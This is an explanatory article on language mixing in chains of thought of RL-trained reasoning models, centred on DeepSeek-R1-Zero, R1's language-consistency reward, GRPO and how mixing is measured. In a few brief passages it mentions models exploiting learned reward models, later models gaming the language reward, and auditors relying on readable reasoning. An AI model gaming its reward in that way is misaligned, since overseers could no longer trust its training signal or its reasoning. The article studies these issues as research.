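# Language mixing in reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, and rewards for staying in one language

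## How rewarding only the answer leaves the language of reasoning open

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. On a hard problem, the chain of thought can run to thousands of words. Sometimes the language changes partway through, which is called language mixing. For example, a model solving a Chinese algebra problem may write a few lines in Chinese, use an English phrase, and go on in Chinese. Language mixing drew attention in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek reported it in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that had learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek then gave its next model, DeepSeek-R1, an extra reward for staying in one language.

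Models were prompted to write out their reasoning before this kind of training existed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, lists the steps that led up to it. Researchers first found that models did better at arithmetic and commonsense questions when prompted to write intermediate steps. Others then sampled several chains of thought and kept the most common answer, or fine-tuned a model on its own chains that had reached correct answers. Reinforcement learning builds on these methods by sampling many attempts, checking them with something outside the model, and changing the model to make the successful attempts more likely.

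### The usual order of training

Developers normally begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text that covers many languages in very unequal amounts. For DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model DeepSeek used to make R1-Zero, the text was mostly Chinese and English. Supervised fine-tuning comes next. People assemble questions with good responses, and the model learns to imitate the responses. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and training then makes high-scoring responses more probable.

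Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* that these stages affect language differently. Pretraining text contains some switching within a passage, though much less than speech does. Fine-tuning examples are mostly in one language each, because people chose them to be readable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older kind, scores responses with a model of human preferences and so also favours one language. A model trained this way has a fairly firm habit of not switching, but it learned that habit from examples, and the next kind of training need not preserve it.

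Outcome-based reinforcement learning, also called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), scores a response by checking its final answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes mathematics training in which a program compares the model's answer with a reference answer and awards 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, the check runs the code against test cases. R1-Zero also received a reward for placing its reasoning between two tags, which was the only requirement on the reasoning.

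DeepSeek rewarded only correct answers and the required tags for two reasons. Its researchers had seen models exploit learned reward models during long training runs, and they suspected that human patterns of reasoning might keep a model from discovering better ones. The second reason also led them to skip supervised fine-tuning for R1-Zero. Under this reward, two responses with the same correct answer and the same tags score equally, whether the reasoning is in Chinese, English, or a mix of the two.

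Whether rewarding only the answer changes the language a model reasons in depends on how training turns rewards into changes in the model.

### GRPO, with a group of four answers

The algorithm behind most of the experiments on language mixing is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the current model writes a group of G answers, chains of thought included. The group had 64 members in *DeepSeekMath* and 16 in the training of R1-Zero. The checker scores every answer, and the algorithm works out how each one did relative to its group:

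$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here r_i is the reward of answer i, and A_i is its advantage. The update then makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely.

If two answers in a group of four are right and two are wrong, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and each wrong answer has −1. *DAPO* (2025), a later variant of the method, gives wrong answers −1 instead of 0, but the four advantages would be the same because the scale of the reward makes no difference. The proportion of right answers does matter. If only one of the four were right, its advantage would be about +1.73 and that of the others about −0.58, so a single right answer is reinforced strongly. If all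 four are right or all four are wrong, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group, a limit that *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) discusses.

The advantage is assigned to the whole answer, so every token in a right answer receives the same +1, whether it is part of the step that solved the problem, a redundant remark, or an English word in a Chinese sentence. *FIPO* (2026) describes this as uniform credit, given regardless of what each token contributed.

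Suppose the question was in Chinese. If one of the right answers and one of the wrong ones contained English, the update leaves the likelihood of mixing roughly unchanged. If both right answers contained English and both wrong ones did not, the update makes English more likely, even if the English had nothing to do with the success. In a single group that may be luck, but over thousands of questions the luck should average out, leaving any real association between a language and getting the answer right. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) explains the move into English this way: a model occasionally tries English on a question in another language, the English attempts succeed more often, and the next round of samples contains more of them.

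Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a case in which the association between reasoning language and correct answers is as strong as it can be. They fine-tuned a small Google model, Gemma-4-E4B-it, on about 2,000 multiple-choice science examples, each tagged A or B. The examples taught the model to answer B questions correctly when it reasoned in Chinese and refuse when it reasoned in English, and to do the reverse on A questions. The model then reasoned in Chinese on 42% of B questions and 40% of A questions. Next, the researchers ran 200 steps of GRPO on B questions alone, with a reward that depended only on the final letter. Chinese reasoning rose to 97% on B and 95% on A. Accuracy therefore rose from 38% to 87% on B but fell from 55% to 11% on A.

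This set-up shows that a reward for the answer alone can determine the language of the reasoning, and that the change can spread to questions outside the training set. The set-up is artificial, as its authors say of their constructions generally, and it does not show how often ordinary training ties a language to success.

The same work includes a small mathematical model. It treats the language model as a mixture of fixed ways of responding, with weights w_i and average rewards r_i, and lets training adjust the weights. The push on way i is w_i(r_i − R), where R is the average reward of the whole mixture. Training drives the weight of any way that earns less than the highest reward toward zero. Among ways that tie for the highest reward, the one that was more common at the start increases its lead as long as some worse way still has weight. So if two languages work equally well, training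 can still favour the one the model already used more. When every way earns the same reward, the push is zero and the weights don't change.

### The KL penalty

GRPO in its original form includes a restraint on how far the model may change. The quantity that training maximises, on average over questions, is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

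The ratio ρ_i is the probability of answer i under the updated model divided by its probability under the version that wrote it. Clipping removes the incentive to push this ratio far beyond 1 in a single round. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, measures how far the probabilities of the model in training, π_θ, have moved from those of a reference model, π_ref, usually a copy from before reinforcement learning began. The weight β sets how strongly the objective penalizes a given departure.

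*DeepSeekMath* estimates the divergence at each token as x − ln x − 1, where x is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the current model's. If the reference model gave an English word a 5% chance at some point in a Chinese sentence, and the model in training now gives it 50%, x is 0.1 and the estimate is about 1.4. The penalty is then 0.056 with the weight of 0.04 from *DeepSeekMath*, and 0.0014 with the weight of 0.001 that DeepSeek chose for R1-Zero. By comparison, a token in a right answer from the group of four has an advantage of 1. This comparison is rough because training responds to the slopes of these terms, not their size, but a penalty this small is unlikely to stop the model from switching languages when switching goes with right answers.

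The choice of reference can weaken the restraint further. During R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps, DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, because the model was bound to move far from its starting point over such a long run. Any drift in wording that had built up before a replacement became part of the new reference and was no longer penalized. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) also resets its reference from time to time, having found that the penalty otherwise comes to dominate and the updates shrink, but it keeps the penalty for stability. *DAPO* drops the penalty altogether, on the grounds that a model learning long reasoning will depart from its starting point anyway.

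Even a fixed reference and a fairly heavy weight may not be enough to keep the language from shifting. Barzdukas and colleagues used a weight of 0.04 with the fine-tuned model as the reference, and Chinese still went from 42% to 97%. If nothing else about the text had changed, that shift would amount to a divergence of about 0.72 per response, or 0.03 after multiplying by the weight, while accuracy on the same questions rose by 0.49. The penalty applies to any change in probabilities, and it is small for a shift to a language that the reference model was already quite likely to use.

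### Three phenomena that are easy to confuse

Language mixing here means using two or more languages within one chain of thought. Li and colleagues give the example of a Chinese sentence about division by zero that ends in the English word "undefined". Linguists call switching between languages code-switching, and bilingual people often do it.

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* uses the term cross-lingual collapse for cases where the whole chain of thought switches out of the question's language, so the finished chain may not mix languages at all. During training on Ukrainian problems, a model comes to reason entirely in English, and its accuracy rises as it switches.

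Giving the final answer in the wrong language is a separate fault, which also occurs in models with no chain of thought. Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024) studied it in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* and called it language confusion. For example, a user writes in Arabic, and the model responds entirely in English or mixes in some English lines or stray words.

A model can reason in English and still answer in Korean, so a count of wrong-language answers reveals little about the language of its reasoning. The literature also blurs the distinction between mixing languages and using the wrong one. Under the heading of language mixing, *DeepSeek-R1* warns that the model may reason and respond in English when the question is in neither English nor Chinese, which need not involve any mixing.

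### How researchers measure consistency

The most common measure of language consistency is the share of words in the target language, usually the language of the question. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* computes this share by deleting mathematical notation, splitting the remaining text into words, and assigning each word to a language by its script, such as Hangul for Korean or Cyrillic for Ukrainian. This method is transparent and takes little computation, but it cannot distinguish languages that share an alphabet, such as English and Spanish.

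Other researchers count whole responses, using a language detector (a program such as fastText that labels the language of a text) to measure the share with the right label. Detectors do poorly on short passages, so Marchisio and colleagues apply fastText line by line, only to lines of more than four words, and look for single foreign words with word lists and character ranges. They pass a response only if all of it is in the right language. *TLPO* (2026) reports a strict measure of that kind alongside the share of words. Its "word pass rate" is a share of words, but Marchisio and colleagues use the same name for a share of responses, so the two figures are not comparable.

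Ignoring formulas, Li and colleagues count switches, the points where a response changes from one language to the other. They also record the share of problems with at least one switch and the share of tokens not in the prompt's language.

How much the choice matters is clear from three imaginary chains of thought, each 200 words long, written in response to a Korean question.

| Chain of thought | Share of words in Korean | Entirely in Korean? | Likely detector label for the whole text | Switches |
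|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean with one English word in the middle | 99.5% | No | Korean | 2 |
| 100 words of Korean, then 100 of English | 50% | No | Either | 1 |
| English throughout | 0% | No | English | 0 |

The all-English chain is the most consistent of the three when measured by number of switches. Length also distorts the strict measure, which counts only chains with no foreign words. If each word had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being foreign, 99.9% of words would be in the target language on average, but only about 37% of thousand-word chains would have no foreign words.

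### Who reads the reasoning

Language mixing matters to users when a product displays the model's reasoning. DeepSeek said it tidied R1's reasoning mainly for product reasons, because mixed languages disrupt comprehension and leave users less satisfied. Marchisio and colleagues set a strict pass mark because they hold that even one slip into another language can make a response harder to understand.

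People who check models also read the chain of thought, to learn how a model reached its answer and whether it did anything it should not have. Their success depends partly on being able to read it. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* lists interpretability, auditing and education among the things at stake when a model's reasoning switches out of the user's language.

These readers can need different things. A Thai student who wants to follow a solution needs Thai, while an English-speaking auditor may be better off if the model reasons in English. Translation helps both to some extent, but it adds a step that can go wrong. The same paper suggests a compromise in which the model reasons without restrictions and then writes a short explanation in the user's language. That would suit the student, but the auditor would still have to check whether the explanation matched the reasoning.

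## DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the first reports of mixed-language reasoning

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero to test whether a language model could learn to reason from a reward for right answers, without human examples of reasoning. The model became very good at mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read, partly because it mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek has published three versions of its account, none of which gives the share of responses that mixed languages. A later count by outside researchers fits DeepSeek's account poorly.

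### The training run

The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the *Nature* version of DeepSeek's account, includes the template used for every question. The template is an instruction to reason first and then answer, with tags around each part. DeepSeek kept it short to avoid favouring any particular way of reasoning. The training questions were in Chinese or English, but the template was in English, so even the Chinese questions had some English around them.

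DeepSeek summed the rewards for a correct answer and for using the tags, with equal weight. If each reward is 1, a wrong answer with the tags gets the same total as a right answer without them, so early in training the model learns the format as well as the mathematics. Once all 16 answers to a question have the tags, they all get the same format reward, and only differences in correctness affect the advantage.

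Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers to each, so the 10,400 steps produced about 5.3 million scored answers. The training ran on 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours, and DeepSeek puts the cost at $202,000.

DeepSeek tested the model during training on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students in which every answer is a number. Average accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. Responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands as the model began to check its work and try other approaches.

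The KL penalty did little to keep the model's wording close to that of DeepSeek-V3-Base, because the penalty had a small weight and its reference model was regularly replaced. In the last 400 steps, the reference was a model that had already gone through 10,000 steps of training. DeepSeek says in the supplement to the *Nature* article that it updated the reference to balance exploration against training stability.

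### What DeepSeek said about the mixing

The *Nature* article describes the mixing more specifically than the first preprint does. It also adds an explanation, which the revised preprint offers only as a possibility.

| Version | AIME accuracy after training | R1-Zero's language mixing | Cause offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First preprint, January 2025 | 71.0% | Responses "may mix multiple languages" | None |
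| *Nature* article, September 2025 | 77.9% | Occasional use of English and Chinese in one response | The base model's training languages |
| Revised preprint, January 2026 | 77.9% | Mixing of English and Chinese | The base model's training languages, as a possibility |

The first preprint of *DeepSeek-R1* lists language mixing and poor readability as drawbacks of R1-Zero, but doesn't name the languages or give a figure for how often the model mixed them. It says that chains of thought "often" mixed languages while DeepSeek was training R1, particularly when the questions were in several languages. R1 had a different starting point, so we can't infer from this how often R1-Zero mixed languages.

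In *Nature*, Guo and colleagues write that R1-Zero was "occasionally combining English and Chinese in a single CoT [chain of thought] response". They attribute this to the base model's training on several languages, especially those two. In the supplement, they write more cautiously that the mostly Chinese and English training data "might be the cause" of the mixing when there is no reward for consistency, and they hedge the same way in the revised preprint. Peer review may account for some of the added detail. *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (Gibney, 2025) reports that DeepSeek responded to the reviewers by clarifying technical points, including the kinds of data it had trained on.

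DeepSeek's explanation accounts for the choice of languages, since a model trained mostly on Chinese and English will probably mix those two and not, say, Thai and Finnish. The explanation doesn't cover why the model would change language in the middle of a solution, or whether changing helped. The English template may also have had an influence, at least for Chinese questions. Separating its effect from that of the training data would take further runs, for example one with a Chinese template for the Chinese questions.

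The most important omission is how often R1-Zero mixed languages, since "occasionally" could mean one response in five or one in five hundred. DeepSeek also doesn't say whether the mixing grew during training, how long the passages in the other language were, or whether mixed responses were right more often than others. In later versions of the paper, DeepSeek plots language consistency over training, but for a much smaller model, which it used to test the reward it had added for R1.

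DeepSeek tracked how often R1-Zero used ten words that three people had chosen as signs of reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify". These words became five to seven times as frequent over the training run. "Wait" was almost absent at first and surged after step 8,000. DeepSeek presents the rise as a sign of more reflection, which is plausible given how much longer the responses became. But all ten words are English, so a move from Chinese to English would also have raised the count.

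R1-Zero's AIME accuracy also changed between versions, from 71.0% in the first preprint to 77.9% in *Nature*. Its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 73.3% to 75.8%, while its scores on two other benchmarks, MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench, stayed the same. It is unclear whether DeepSeek retested the same model or used a later one, so the January and September descriptions of mixing may not refer to the same model.

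### A count by outside researchers

Li and colleagues measured language mixing in R1-Zero and R1 on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, giving each problem in both English and Chinese. Neither model switched languages with English prompts. The results with Chinese prompts were as follows.

| Measure, Chinese prompts | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with at least one switch | 10.9% | 27.1% |
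| Average switches per problem | 0.21 | 4.39 |
| Average tokens between switches | 7,049 | 688 |
| Tokens not in Chinese | 0.82% | 0.38% |

R1 switched languages on more than twice as many problems as R1-Zero, even though DeepSeek had rewarded R1 for staying in one language. With 500 problems, a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Longer answers don't explain it either, since R1 also switched about ten times as often per token.

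In the last row of the table, R1-Zero has the higher percentage of English tokens, even though R1 switches languages far more often. Multiplying the switches per problem by the tokens between switches gives an average answer of roughly 1,500 tokens for R1-Zero and 3,000 for R1. At the percentages in the table, both models wrote about a dozen English tokens per answer on average, which is a larger share of R1-Zero's shorter answers. R1 made some twenty times as many switches, so its English must have come mostly in single words and short phrases. R1-Zero's came in longer passages, or perhaps in a few answers written wholly in English. Four such answers out of 500 would make up nearly all of its 0.82% without adding any switches.

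This difference may partly reconcile the two accounts. A Chinese reader can probably get past an English term more easily than an English paragraph, so R1-Zero's reasoning could have been harder to read even if it switched less often. DeepSeek never defined mixing or published a count, and its researchers may have judged it by how the text read.

### Why the decoding method matters

Li and colleagues suggest that their use of greedy decoding may also explain the conflict. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling picks one at random according to the probabilities, so less likely tokens sometimes appear.

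Suppose at 20 points in a solution the model gives a Chinese word a 95% chance and an English word 5%. Greedy decoding picks the Chinese word all 20 times. If the model samples from these probabilities instead, about 64% of its solutions will contain at least one English word. The same model could therefore appear to mix languages in none of its solutions or in most of them, depending on the decoding method.

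Sampling settings also affect how much mixing appears. For its benchmark tests, DeepSeek used a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens even more likely, and a cut-off that keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach 95%. In the example, the temperature lowers the English word's chance from 5% to about 0.7%, and the cut-off then removes it, so the word would never appear, just as with greedy decoding. But when DeepSeek collected R1-Zero's responses as raw material for training R1, it sampled at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Its researchers may well have seen more mixing in those responses than in a benchmark run.

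Greedy decoding can also exaggerate mixing. If the English word had a 60% chance and the Chinese word 40%, greedy decoding would choose English every time. The order of the two models would reverse only if R1-Zero's English words were mostly less likely choices and R1's were highly likely ones. That is possible, but checking it would require sampled answers from both models to the same problems.

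DeepSeek advises against testing long reasoning with greedy decoding because DeepSeek found that it makes models repeat themselves and makes results vary widely between checkpoints (saved versions of a model in training). Repetition could have inflated R1's number of language switches, because a Chinese sentence containing one English word adds two switches each time it recurs. Repetition would have much less effect on the share of problems with at least one switch.

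The decoding method doesn't explain why R1 switched languages on more than a quarter of the Chinese problems after training that rewarded staying in one language. DeepSeek's warning that R1 can still mix languages concerns questions in languages other than Chinese and English. The absence of switches with English prompts is also hard to reconcile with the revised preprint, which says that without proper control, responses may mix languages "regardless of the language used in the query". Rare English-to-Chinese switches might appear under sampling or on other kinds of questions.

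R1-Zero switched languages on 10.9% of the Chinese problems, not far above the 8.4% for DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek made from the same base model with ordinary fine-tuning and human preferences. This test therefore gives little sign that training on correct answers alone made R1-Zero much more prone to mixing than an ordinary chat model. The test may have been too easy to bring out more mixing. R1-Zero solves about 96% of MATH-500, and its answers of 1,500 tokens give it less room to switch than the much longer ones it writes on hard problems.

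### The reports about OpenAI's o1

In January 2025, shortly before the first DeepSeek preprint, Kyle Wiggers reported in TechCrunch that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 also sometimes switched to Chinese, Persian or another language while working on a question in English. He based this on users' online posts. One user said the model switched to Chinese halfway through, although nothing in the conversation had been in Chinese. OpenAI had not explained why this happened.

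Researchers guessed at why o1 switched languages. Ted Xiao of Google DeepMind suspected the influence of expert reasoning data that AI developers buy from Chinese companies. Others objected that o1 was just as likely to switch to Hindi or Thai. Tiezhen Wang, an engineer at Hugging Face, compared the model to a bilingual person who does arithmetic in Chinese because each digit is a single syllable. Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta pointed out that a model processes all text as tokens, with no separate concept of language.

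DeepSeek gave R1-Zero no human-written reasoning to imitate before reinforcement learning, and it still mixed languages. So paid reasoning data in another language, the first of these guesses, isn't necessary for mixing, though it could still have contributed to o1's mixing.

Outsiders could not find out because OpenAI had not released the model or described its training data, and it showed users a summary of o1's reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. The Chinese that users saw might have come from the reasoning or from the step that summarised it. Luca Soldaini of the non-profit Allen Institute for AI told TechCrunch that claims of this kind about a deployed system were impossible to back up because the models are so opaque. DeepSeek, by contrast, released R1-Zero for anyone to download, so Li and colleagues could count its language switches.

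## DeepSeek-R1 and its reward for staying in one language

DeepSeek built R1 to reason as well as R1-Zero in a form that people could read. To keep the reasoning in one language, DeepSeek fine-tuned the model on cleaned-up examples, added a language-consistency reward to the reinforcement learning, and filtered mixed-language text out of a later set of examples. The reward is the best known of these measures, partly because DeepSeek said it slightly lowered the model's performance. The published evidence for that drop is one comparison on a much smaller model, in which mathematics scores stayed about the same and coding scores fell a little.

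### R1's four stages of training

DeepSeek again started from DeepSeek-V3-Base. Before any reinforcement learning, it fine-tuned this model on several thousand worked solutions, a step it calls the cold start. It built this data from the outputs of R1-Zero, which generated several solutions to each of thousands of questions. DeepSeek kept the solutions with correct final answers and a readable format, filtering out those that were repetitive or mixed languages.

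According to *DeepSeek-R1*, human annotators then rewrote some of the reasoning in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote more of it using their versions as examples, and people checked the results. DeepSeek also had its chat model, DeepSeek-V3, refine the text, instructing it to "Translate the thinking process to the same language as the question." Translation also corrects reasoning written wholly in English for a Chinese question, which a filter for mixed languages could let through.

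The rewriting changed the style of the reasoning as well as its language. R1-Zero usually wrote "we" or avoided the first person, while R1 more often writes "I", which DeepSeek believes users find more engaging. DeepSeek warns that this style may lead people to trust the model too much. It also says that R1-Zero's unedited reasoning may have the potential to go beyond the limits of human habits. So if the cold start changed the model's accuracy, the cause could be the language, the style, or the order of steps in the examples.

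The second stage was reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, much as for R1-Zero. DeepSeek added the language-consistency reward at this stage because the model still mixed languages during this training, even after the cold start.

For the third stage, DeepSeek had the second-stage model write several solutions to each question and kept only the correct ones, a method called rejection sampling. It also threw out chains of thought that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples, and DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual question answering and other tasks. It then started again from DeepSeek-V3-Base and fine-tuned it on the whole collection, so the second-stage model influenced R1 only through those of its solutions that passed the filters.

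The last stage was more reinforcement learning, this time with general requests as well as reasoning questions. Learned reward models scored the responses to general requests. DeepSeek applied the helpfulness model only to the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. That model therefore could not penalise language mixing in the chain of thought. The harmlessness model scored the whole response.

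### How DeepSeek calculates the reward

The reward is the share of words in the chain of thought that belong to the target language:

$$r_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{number of words in the chain of thought}}$$

DeepSeek adds the language score directly to the other rewards. If a Chinese chain of thought has 1,000 words and 80 of them are English, its language score is 0.92. A correct final answer adds 1, so the total is 1.92, leaving out the format reward.

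Because the language score can't exceed 1, a correct answer never earns a lower total than a wrong one, however much it mixes languages. They tie only when the correct answer has no words in the target language and the wrong answer is entirely in that language.

The score depends on the number of foreign words, not their position. Eighty English words scattered through a Chinese solution lower the score as much as a single eighty-word English passage. One English word in a 1,000-word chain of thought lowers it by only 0.001.

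DeepSeek doesn't fully specify how it calculates the language reward. The target language is presumably the language of the question, as in the cold start. Chinese is written without spaces, so the word count depends on how a program divides the text, and DeepSeek doesn't give a rule for this. It also doesn't say whether formulas, variable names and lines of code count as words. If they do, a model that reasons in Chinese about a program loses some of its reward whenever it quotes the code.

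Counting words removes the need for a learned judge to score the output. In one DeepSeek run that used a learned reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while the trained model got worse at programming-contest problems. A fixed formula avoids that kind of error, although later work found other ways for models to game a language reward.

### What the reward does in a group of four

GRPO compares each answer only with the others in its group, so the effect of the language score depends on how else those answers differ. For example, if all four answers to a question are correct but two contain some words in another language, the answers differ in language score but not in correctness.

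| Answer | Correct | Language score | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | 1.00 | 2.00 | +0.90 |
| Second | Yes | 1.00 | 2.00 | +0.90 |
| Third | Yes | 0.96 | 1.96 | −0.30 |
| Fourth | Yes | 0.92 | 1.92 | −1.51 |

The mean total is 1.97 and the standard deviation is about 0.033. The fourth answer's total is only 0.05 below the mean, but dividing by such a small standard deviation gives it an advantage of −1.51. Without the language reward, all four advantages would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group. The reward makes training discourage the fourth answer more strongly than it would discourage a wrong answer in a group with two right and two wrong.

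Only the proportions of the differences in language matter here, not their size. Scores of 1.00, 1.00, 0.60 and 0.20 would give the same four advantages. Cutting the weight of the language reward to a tenth would also leave them unchanged, because the deviations and the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor.

In a group of 16, the size DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, the effect can be even stronger. If all 16 answers are correct and just one contains a foreign word, that answer has an advantage of about −3.87, whether it contains one such word or a hundred. (Some software adds a small constant to the standard deviation, which would soften this for very small differences.)

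Now suppose two answers are correct with language scores of 0.92, and two are wrong with scores of 1.00. The totals are 1.92, 1.92, 1.00 and 1.00. The mean is 1.46 and the standard deviation is 0.46, so the correct answers have advantages of +1 and the wrong ones −1. These are the same advantages as with no language reward, so training reinforces the mixed answers, including their foreign words, just as strongly.

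If language and correctness vary independently, the language score has a small effect. For example, suppose two correct answers have language scores of 1.00 and 0.92, and so do two wrong answers. The advantages are about +1.08 and +0.92 for the correct answers and −0.92 and −1.08 for the wrong ones. Training still reinforces the correct answer that mixes languages, but slightly less than the other correct answer.

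The reward therefore acts mainly as a tiebreaker, with most influence on questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. If a model solves a question 95% of the time, all 16 answers will be correct in about 44% of groups. If it solves the question half the time, the 16 answers will almost never be all correct or all wrong. So if mixing languages helps only on hard problems that the model sometimes solves, this reward does little to prevent mixing on those problems, though habits learned on easier questions may carry over.

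Four wrong answers with the language scores in the table would have the same advantages as the four correct ones. Training would then make two wrong answers more likely because they stayed in one language. This could reduce accuracy somewhat, even if mixing languages had never helped the model reason.

### The comparison with and without the reward

The first preprint of *DeepSeek-R1*, posted in January 2025, reported that the language reward slightly reduced performance, but gave no data. It attributed the finding to ablation experiments, which remove one component of a system to see what it contributes. Guo and colleagues published the results that September in the supplement to the *Nature* article, which describes one such experiment.

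The experiment used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which has about a hundredth as many parameters as R1. DeepSeek had made it by distillation, which means training a small model, in this case Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on text produced with a larger one. DeepSeek trained the distilled model further by reinforcement learning for about 5,000 steps, once with the language reward and once without it.

| | Without the language reward | With the language reward |
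|---|---|---|
| Language consistency | Gradually declined | Stayed stable |
| Mathematics (AIME) | Comparable | Comparable |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | Slightly better | Slightly worse |

Guo and colleagues show these results as curves and don't state final values in the text. The consistency axis is labeled from 0.86 to 1.00, so even without the reward the model seems to have kept roughly 85% or more of its words in the target language. The axis for LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, is labeled from 38% to 50%. That range covers both the improvement during training and the gap between the two runs, so the gap is probably only a few percentage points.

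The decline in consistency is the clearer result. DeepSeek had fine-tuned the model on examples filtered to remove mixed languages, but the model still became less consistent in its language when reinforcement learning rewarded only the answers. With the added reward for staying in one language, it remained consistent for the whole run.

### How much this says about a tradeoff

DeepSeek reports that rewarding the model for staying in one language slightly degraded its performance, but the loss appeared on only one of the two benchmarks in the experiment. This result doesn't establish that a model reasons worse whenever training keeps it to one language.

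Even the coding loss may be partly due to chance. DeepSeek doesn't mention repeating either run with a different random seed, and the curves have no error bars. Two reinforcement learning runs with identical settings can end with somewhat different scores, so one run of each kind can't show that the reward caused a small gap. DeepSeek tested for statistical significance when comparing R1 with other companies' models, but reports no such test here. Chance could also have hidden a loss in mathematics. The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so consistently solving one fewer would lower the score by 3.3 points, and two curves that far apart might still look comparable.

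A larger model may also behave differently. Staying in one language might hurt its performance less because it is better at both languages, or more because it has learned more useful ways to switch. DeepSeek could have tested this at full size by repeating the first stage of reinforcement learning without the language reward. That should have cost less than training R1, which DeepSeek puts at $82,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

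The problems in AIME and LiveCodeBench are in English, so the two benchmarks provide little evidence about reasoning in Chinese. Outside researchers found no language switches when they gave R1 and R1-Zero problems in English. If the small model also mixed languages mainly on Chinese questions, tests in English would miss most of the direct effect of stopping the mixing. DeepSeek doesn't break down the consistency scores or the accuracy by language.

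The starting point limits the comparison further. In describing the experiment, DeepSeek says the small model had the same cold-start data as R1, but elsewhere it says it made its distilled models with the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage. DeepSeek had filtered both datasets for mixed languages. Both runs therefore began with a model that already tended to reason in one language, and the experiment measured the performance lost by keeping it that way. Training the model to reason in one language in the first place may also have reduced its performance. To measure both effects together, DeepSeek would have had to start from a model like R1-Zero, which had never been trained on filtered examples.

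The coding loss also has several possible explanations. The model may have reasoned better about programs when it could switch languages. The reward may have counted English names in code as foreign words and so discouraged useful references to the code. Or training may have reinforced wrong answers for staying in one language, as in the tied groups above. Only the first explanation would mean that mixing languages helps the model reason. A third run that rewarded some harmless feature of the text, such as short paragraphs, could separate it from the others. If coding performance fell as much in that run, the cause would probably be the added reward in general rather than the restriction on language.

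The scores of R1's intermediate versions can't settle the matter either. *DeepSeek-R1 (Nature Version)*, a set of online reading notes, points out that R1-Zero scored higher on AIME than Dev2, the version of R1 from the first stage of reinforcement learning, and suggests that the language reward may have weakened the model's reasoning. But accuracy on AIME had already dropped in Dev1, the version made by cold-start fine-tuning, before DeepSeek introduced the language reward.

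The finished R1 scored higher than R1-Zero on AIME (79.8% against 77.9%) and LiveCodeBench (65.9% against 50.0%), but lower on GPQA Diamond (71.5% against 75.8%). Their training differed in so many ways that none of these gaps can be attributed to the language reward. The large gain in coding does show that the rest of the training outweighed any loss the reward caused there.

### Why DeepSeek accepted the loss

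DeepSeek said it kept the reward because it "aligns with human preferences" and makes the reasoning more readable. The company evidently thought this was worth a slight drop in scores, which is reasonable for a product that shows its reasoning to users. It measured the drop but didn't report any test of the benefit in which people compared reasoning from models trained with and without the reward.

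DeepSeek reports that, a week after its release, R1 shared first place on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous models. Those votes compare R1 with other companies' models on everything about their responses, so they can't show how much users cared about the language of the reasoning.

### The mixing that remained in R1

Nature Asia reports in its Japanese summary of the *Nature* article that R1 still mixes languages at times and is optimised only for Chinese and English. DeepSeek hopes to improve this in later versions.

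Much of R1's problem with other languages comes from its training data. Every question in its reinforcement learning, including about 80,000 reasoning questions, was in Chinese or English. The language reward therefore never targeted Thai or Korean, and R1 was never penalised for reasoning in English about a Thai question. R1 could have learned from Chinese and English alone to match the language of any question, but it seems not to have learned this reliably, since DeepSeek warns that it may fall back on English.

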